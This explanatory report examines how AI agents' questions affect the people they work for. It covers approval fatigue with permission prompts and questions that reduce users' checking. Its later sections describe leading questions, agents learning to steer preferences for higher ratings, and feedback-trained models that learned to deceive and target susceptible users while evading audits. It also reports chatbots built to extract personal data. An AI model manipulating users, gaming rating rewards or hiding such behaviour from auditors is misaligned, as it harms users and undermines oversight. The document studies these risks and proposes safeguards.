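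jc-aiwiki, an online wiki that summarises the study, reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which beginners approve each step and so seldom need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong.

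This suggests that people prefer agents that act first and accept corrections, but there are other possible explanations. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by the Greek Courier, includes Anthropic's caution that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some people may have been changing a setting they had never wanted. People who disliked the agent had also probably left long before their 750th session. Programmers can usually undo a change to their code, too, so watching the agent instead of approving each action is safer for them than for someone whose agent sends emails.

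A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At that rate, even a slightly annoying habit adds up. Usage records can show how many questions an agent asked, but not which ones people were glad to get.

### Approval fatigue

The clearest sign that people tire of an agent's requests comes from permission prompts, rather than from questions about what the principal wants. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. It describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

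A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, since most of the commands may have been fine. By August the rate was 97%, but users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented (Vonk 2026, *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*). The same people still seem to object when a request gives them something to decide. But a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command, so attention may not explain the whole difference.

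Anthropic also ran a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) reports that human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a person who caught 13.6% of them would have to review more than 7,000 prompts to stop one. Testers may have been less careful than people protecting their own files, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer prompts. Even so, the gap is wide enough to support the Meta executives' worry that people would start approving by reflex.

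Developers have responded by making their agents ask less. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on three of Anthropic's subscription plans have started in auto mode, in which a classifier checks commands instead of asking the user to do so. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic presents the change as a way to let the agent work longer on its own and to catch dangerous commands more often. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, says that only about 7% of chats in its own automatic review mode interrupt the user at all.

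A classifier can detect dangerous commands, but it can't determine whether the principal wanted the reports archived or deleted. Removing needless approvals could therefore leave people with more attention for questions that only they can answer. Fatigue may affect their answers to those questions too, though they can't answer a choice between two options with a reflexive "yes". They can still go along with whatever the agent seems to prefer, as professional analysts did 86% of the time in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

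### Studying people who live with an agent

The existing studies each lack something important. Mark and colleagues measured stress in people who were interrupted, but the interruptions brought no benefit. Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit of asking questions with simulated users instead of people. Anthropic's usage records come from real work, but nobody randomly assigned people to agents that asked more or fewer questions.

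A better study would have several hundred people use an agent for their own email, files and errands for at least a month. The researchers would randomly vary how many questions the agent may ask per task, from none to no limit, and whether it asks immediately or saves its questions for a convenient time. They would record how long people take to answer, how many questions they ignore, how often they have to correct the result and whether they switch the agent off. Short surveys at random moments could measure stress that doesn't affect how long people take to work.

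The study should also measure how much participants value their attention. Participants could occasionally choose between an agent that asks one more question and one that is somewhat more likely to get the task wrong. Their choices would show whether they value a unit of attention above or below 1.8 points, the value at which a limit of three questions becomes worthwhile in customer service. These values will probably vary a great deal, since people already differ in how they like a system to question them.

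A month would also be long enough to see whether the burden of answering changes. If people answer carefully in the first week and type "whatever you think" by the fourth, each question makes the next one more burdensome. An agent that applies the same penalty to every question would then ask too many questions, and would get worse answers the longer it kept asking.

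## When questions change what people want or accept

Even a principal who answers every question carefully can come off worse, because a question can affect the person who answers it as well as inform the agent. With the old reports, this could happen in several ways:

- After answering two questions about the archive, the principal may assume the agent has understood and not check which files it moved.
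- A question such as "Shall I keep the ones you need for the audit?" may convince the principal that there is an audit.
- An agent that earns its reward from satisfied principals may learn to steer them towards whatever it does best.
- The agent may ask about the principal's salary or health when the answer makes no difference to the folder but is useful to someone else.

### Less checking after questions

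Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) tested whether clarifying questions affect how closely people check the answer that follows. They recruited 180 people online and gave each three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and a preference left open. The assistant asked half the participants about two of the preferences before answering, and gave the other half an answer straight away.

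Each participant received one correct answer and two that each broke one requirement. In one case, someone needs a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant asks whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it. The faulty answer matches their choice but recommends a lock that takes two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find every error by comparing the answer with them. Participants accepted the answer as it was or picked paragraphs they wanted changed.

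| Measure | No questions | Questions first | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct answers | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted faulty answers | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 66% | No |
| Named the error when asking for changes | 38% | 30% | No |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the error | 50% | 40% | No |
| Opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |
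| Confidence in using a faulty answer (0–100) | 56.8 | 63.1 | No |
| Time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |

People who had answered questions also felt the assistant understood their needs better and were more satisfied with it. They didn't trust it significantly more, or find its answers significantly more useful or easier to evaluate.

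Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct answers and 13 for faulty ones. The questions therefore made people more accepting of both, without making them noticeably worse at telling the two apart. Whether this helps overall depends on how often the assistant is wrong. At these acceptance rates, questions have to prevent a quarter of an assistant's errors to keep the number of accepted errors from rising. The questions in this study couldn't prevent any, because the researchers planted the same errors for both groups.

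Participants who had answered questions also accepted more faulty answers when the error was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was in the remaining part (43%). They named 23% of the errors in the parts it had asked about and 37% of the others. Both differences were significant. They later said they had noticed 37% and 43% of the errors, respectively, but this difference was not significant. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the decision feel settled, although the person has only stated a preference and nobody has checked the requirement.

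Some of these results have another explanation. The assistant followed the participant's preferences after asking about them, but when it hadn't asked, the software picked between two options at random. Some people in the group without questions probably rejected a faulty answer because they disliked the option it recommended, without noticing the error. This would explain why the gap between the groups shrinks from 13 points to a non-significant 9 when only the faulty paragraph counts. The same problem affects the comparison between errors close to a question and errors elsewhere.

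Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of asking from the effect of a more personal answer. Researchers could separate the two by collecting everyone's preferences a week earlier, personalising every answer, and having the assistant ask only half the participants again. They should also use decisions with real consequences, since nobody in this study had to live in the apartment they chose.

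Participants left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 90% of the cases where they later said they had only suspected a problem, almost the same as the 92% where they had noticed nothing. Where they said they had noticed the error, the figure was 24%.

### Leading questions and false memories

The questions in that experiment were balanced, unlike leading questions, because each offered two options with a benefit and a drawback. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) defines leading questions as those that steer an answer by introducing new content, presupposing something or implicitly judging what the person has said.

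Psychologists have studied such questions since the 1970s, when Elizabeth Loftus showed that people's estimates of a car's speed in a filmed accident depended on whether the question used a word like "hit" or "bumped". In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, which Loftus co-wrote, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots strengthen this effect. They showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. A quarter went straight to a memory test. The rest first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

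Some participants answered these questions on a survey form, some in a scripted chat window, and others in conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-4, which commented on their answers. The table shows how many of the five false details people remembered as true.

| Before the memory test | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
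| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so a chat window alone didn't make misleading questions more harmful. The GPT-4 chatbot was significantly more harmful than either, but the researchers had instructed it to confirm false details and elaborate on them. When one participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match its records. The participant later reported having seen the tattoo.

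The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot designed to mislead can do, not what an ordinary assistant does. On the first day, people who had talked to the GPT-4 chatbot had 3.4 times as many false memories as people who had answered no questions. A week later they had 1.8 times as many, because the second group had begun to misremember too.

Later studies only partly confirm the danger. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article and then either read a summary of it or discuss it with a chatbot. A misleading chatbot caused more false memories than a misleading summary. But Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, found that witnesses remembered more in a later interview if a chatbot had first asked them a short series of systematic questions.

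In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025), either ChatGPT or an untrained adult interviewed each of 78 children aged six to eight about a staged event they had watched. ChatGPT drew out less false information in total, but only because it asked fewer questions. Both kinds of interviewer drew out about the same amount of false information per question, and about the same share of their questions were of the kind experts recommend, such as "Tell me what happened."

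*Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* describes two further experiments with children. HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), a summary by a European crime-prevention institute, reports that the children talked more and later recalled the event more accurately when a language model had led the friendly opening conversation. But when the models wrote the questions about the event itself, they used fewer open prompts than trained interviewers did and caused more errors about its central details.

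Leading questions can distort a principal's memory of an instruction, as they can a witness's memory of a crime. Suppose the agent asks about "the drafts you wanted to keep", the principal goes along, and the agent confirms that it will keep them as requested. Both may later treat keeping the drafts as the principal's decision, although the idea came from the agent's question.

### Why an agent might learn to steer

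The chatbot in the witness study misled people because the researchers told it to. An agent could also learn to do so by itself if steering people raises its score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a group that includes Stuart Russell, analyse this incentive by letting the person's preferences θ change in response to the agent's actions. Developers then have to choose whose wishes count:

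Score by current wishes = Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}; θ_t)

Score by initial wishes = Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}; θ_0)

As in an assistance game, s is the situation, a is the agent's action, and R is the reward. The formulas differ only in whether the person judges each step by their wishes at the time or by the wishes they started with.

Suppose an agent books holidays for customers who are equally likely to want a beach holiday (A) or a walking tour (B). The agent is better at beach holidays, so a customer who wants one values the result at 10, while a customer who wants a walking tour values theirs at 6. If the agent asks a neutral question and books what each person wants, the average value is 8.

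Now suppose the agent asks, "Wouldn't you rather just relax by the sea?", and four in five of the walkers change their minds. The agent books beach holidays for 90% of its customers. By their new wishes, the average value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6

By the wishes they had before the question, a beach holiday is worth only 2 to a walker, so the average is

0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.4

If the question converts a share x of the walkers, the agent scores 8 + 2x by their new wishes and 8 − 2x by their old ones. An agent that collects ratings after the holiday therefore gains from even a slight nudge. The problem won't show up in the ratings, because the converted walkers really are pleased. Unlike the agent that hid coffee prices to learn its principal's taste, this one changes people's tastes to make them easier to please.

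Scoring by initial wishes removes the incentive in this example but can cause a different problem. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one loses 100 points by his initial wishes, and showing him each later one gains 100 points by his new wishes. The total over ten steps is 800 points, so a system that scores by his wishes at each step will convert him. A system that scores by his initial wishes won't convert him, but if he is already a believer when it meets him, it will keep him a believer. Similarly, a therapy chatbot might encourage unhealthy thoughts that its user would otherwise have come to question.

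Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring an agent when preferences change. Each either allowed some undesirable influence or was so restrictive that the agent could do nothing in many settings. They also point out that you can't tell from the mathematics which influence is bad, because the same numbers can describe different situations. If A is giving up smoking and B is a cheaper brand of cigarettes, many people would be glad that the question changed four out of five minds.

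### Learning processes that an agent can bias

Steering can also corrupt what an agent learns. Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike and colleagues analysed this in 2020 for agents that learn their goal while acting on it. They call a learning process riggable if the agent can push it towards a goal that is easier to achieve. An agent with such a process may even choose an action that is worse by the standards of every goal it considers possible, because the action changes which goal it ends up with.

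An unriggable process rules this out, since nothing the agent does can change what it expects to conclude on average. In the holiday example, the agent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a customer wants the beach. A neutral question will make it certain one way or the other, but its belief averaged over the possible answers is still 50%. If it asks the leading question and takes the answers at face value, that average rises to 90%, so it has rigged the result.

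The agent can correct for this if it knows how strongly its wording steers people. Of every ten customers who answer the leading question, nine choose the beach, but only five of those nine wanted it beforehand. Hearing "the beach" should therefore raise the agent's belief about the customer's original wish only from 50% to 56%. The leading question gives only 0.11 bits of information about that wish, compared with 1 bit from the neutral question, so an agent whose goal is to learn it has no reason to steer people.

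Armstrong and colleagues also proved that a learning process is unriggable if the agent learns about facts that its actions can't change, such as what a customer wanted before the conversation. But many principals construct their preferences as they answer, so they have no settled wish beforehand for the agent to learn, and the wording of its questions will influence the result whatever the agent intends.

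### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Models learn to exploit this kind of incentive, at least with simulated users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models with reinforcement learning on user feedback such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive susceptible users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

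This makes the behaviour hard to find. If one user in fifty is a target, an auditor who reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of seeing none of the manipulation. With 100 users, the chance is still 13%. The manipulation would also barely affect an average over all users.

The result doesn't show that commercial assistants do this. The researchers wrote the simulated users and chose how susceptible they were, and real people may give less predictable feedback. But the finding is a reason for caution when training agents on whole conversations. Rewarding an agent for how the whole conversation goes can teach it to ask useful questions, but if the reward comes from users' ratings, it can also teach the agent to change users in ways that raise those ratings.

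### Questions that draw out private information

A question can also harm someone without changing their mind, if it gets them to reveal something they would rather have kept private. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues built chatbots to do this and had 502 people talk to them (*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, 2025). Participants chose their own topics and learned the real aim only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data.

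The researchers made four kinds of chatbot from three open-weight models by changing only the written instructions. Ordinary chatbots received no special instructions. Direct chatbots asked for personal details throughout the conversation. A third kind gave the user something helpful before asking. The fourth kind, which the researchers call reciprocal, also showed sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

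All three kinds of malicious chatbot obtained significantly more personal data than the ordinary one. The direct and helpful chatbots obtained the most, with no significant difference between them, perhaps because more than half of the direct chatbots were helpful without being told to be. People rated these chatbots as riskier for privacy, thought their questions less relevant, and more often admitted to giving false details.

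The reciprocal chatbot got fewer details than the other malicious ones, but people trusted it as much as they trusted the ordinary chatbot and were just as unlikely to say they had lied to it. One participant said it made them "feel comfortable enough to share more information". The researchers could confirm 40 cases of false data by checking answers against the recruitment site's records. The direct and helpful chatbots together accounted for 33 of these, and the reciprocal one for four. The count of disclosures includes false details, so it probably overstates the advantage of asking bluntly.

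The conversation itself seems to have made a large difference. Zhan and colleagues also tried a form that offered a more personalised chat in return for personal data, and 24% of people disclosed something, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to the malicious chatbots. Most of the details were fairly harmless, such as age, hobbies and country, and participants may have been more open than usual because they knew they were taking part in a university study. But a personal agent can ask questions over months, and has a good reason for many of them.

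Questions that draw out personal information are hard to police because useful agents also need to ask them. An agent that books a flight needs a date of birth, and one that plans meals needs to know about allergies. These agents differ from a malicious chatbot in that the answers change what they do for their principals. If an agent would book the same flight whatever its principal earns, knowing the salary is worth nothing to the principal, and a question about it must serve some other purpose.

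### A test for manipulative questions

These findings suggest a test that researchers could apply to an agent's questions. A question is manipulative if it meets two conditions:

1. Compared with other reasonable wordings, or with not asking, it moves people towards an answer or a disclosure that benefits the agent's score, its developer or a third party.
2. People object when they learn how the question affects answers and who benefits.

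The first condition comes from the work on incentives and rigged learning, and researchers can check it by giving randomly chosen people different wordings and comparing the answers. The second resembles Kanwal and Tran's requirement of reflective endorsement, and researchers can check it by explaining the experiment to participants and letting them change their answers or withdraw what they revealed.

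Both conditions are necessary. "Most people in your office keep these reports. Shall I archive them?" will probably lead more people to choose archiving, but few will mind if the statement is true and the agent says it to prevent a mistake. They might well mind if they learned that the agent says it because archiving is quicker and earns it better ratings. People may dislike a blunt question about their health, but it is only tactless if the agent needs the answer to book a suitable hotel.

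### Objections to the test

One objection is that the test needs a neutral question for comparison, and there may not be one. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the figures were equivalent. They conclude that asking about a preference is always an intervention. The order of the options may matter too. Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024) point out that the way a spoken search system arranges its clarifying options might reinforce what people already believe, and that researchers have yet to explore this fully.

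The test can account for this by comparing several wordings without treating any of them as neutral. When the answers differ, the agent can present both versions or vary the order, but it should not pick the version that makes its own job easier.

The second condition faces a more serious objection, because a question that changes what people want may also change what they object to. The walkers who now want a beach holiday may hear the explanation and say they are glad the agent asked. Researchers could instead describe the question to similar people who haven't answered it, and ask whether they would accept an agent using it on them. But this judges the question by people's initial wishes, so it could also rule out one that persuades a smoker to quit. Given what Carroll and colleagues found about the eight ways of scoring, no version of the test is likely to avoid both errors. Developers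 would have to decide which error is worse for each use. They have little reason to allow influence that people would reject beforehand in shopping and travel, whereas a health programme can ask at the start for consent to persuade.

The test could also miss manipulation that affects only a few people. If the wording changes the answers of 2% of users, a comparison of averages needs tens of thousands of participants to detect it reliably. Researchers would do better to look for users whom the agent treats differently and test its questions on people like them. They could start with people whose preferences are weak or uncertain, because Kanwal and Tran's review reports that making a choice changes such preferences most often.

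Even balanced questions can do harm. Those in *Is That Clear?* didn't push anyone towards a particular option, and participants found them relevant and useful, but they spent less time checking what came next. Calling such questions manipulative would stretch the word too far, so reduced checking needs its own remedy.

### Safeguards that researchers have measured

The most direct safeguard against leading questions is to check for them. Anugraha and colleagues checked the questions that two AI systems, SparkMe and MimiTalk, asked when interviewing 70 workers about their use of AI. Another language model scored every question from 1 to 3 for how much it steered the answer, with 3 meaning the least steering. SparkMe averaged 2.96 and MimiTalk 2.97. Only two of SparkMe's questions and three of MimiTalk's received the lowest score.

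These scores are less reassuring than they look. The researchers merged the top three levels of the original five-level scale because their definitions were so similar, which means a mildly leading question could still get the top score. Five experts also read 20 of the transcripts and rated how well the interviewer avoided imposing its own assumptions. SparkMe scored 3.75 out of 5 and MimiTalk 4.20. The difference wasn't significant in such a small sample, but some experts remarked that SparkMe's questions could be long and heavily framed, while MimiTalk's were shorter and more neutral. SparkMe was the better interviewer in other ways, with significantly higher ratings for following up on what people said. An agent that builds on people's answers has more opportunities to suggest answers to them, so an audit should examine follow-up questions especially carefully.

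Open questions also help. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the recommended kinds of question drew more correct information from children, regardless of who asked them. An agent could ask "What would you like to happen to these reports?" before offering any options. Answering takes more effort from the principal, who may have little to say if they haven't thought about it.

Safeguards against learned manipulation have a mixed record. Williams and Carroll tried adding safety training and having another language model filter out harmful conversations during training. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, and sometimes the manipulation became subtler. Developers could also reward an agent only for results in the near future, so it has less time to benefit from changing someone's mind. Carroll and colleagues' analysis suggests this removes some incentives to influence people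 but can create others.

To counter reduced checking, Zheng and colleagues propose that the assistant double-check the parts of its answer that it asked about, since people are least likely to catch errors there. It could also ask the principal to compare the finished plan with their requirements. They haven't tested either idea, but they cite earlier experiments in which making people stop and think reduced their reliance on bad advice from AI. People liked those systems less, so an agent rewarded according to users' ratings would have a reason to drop the step that protects them.
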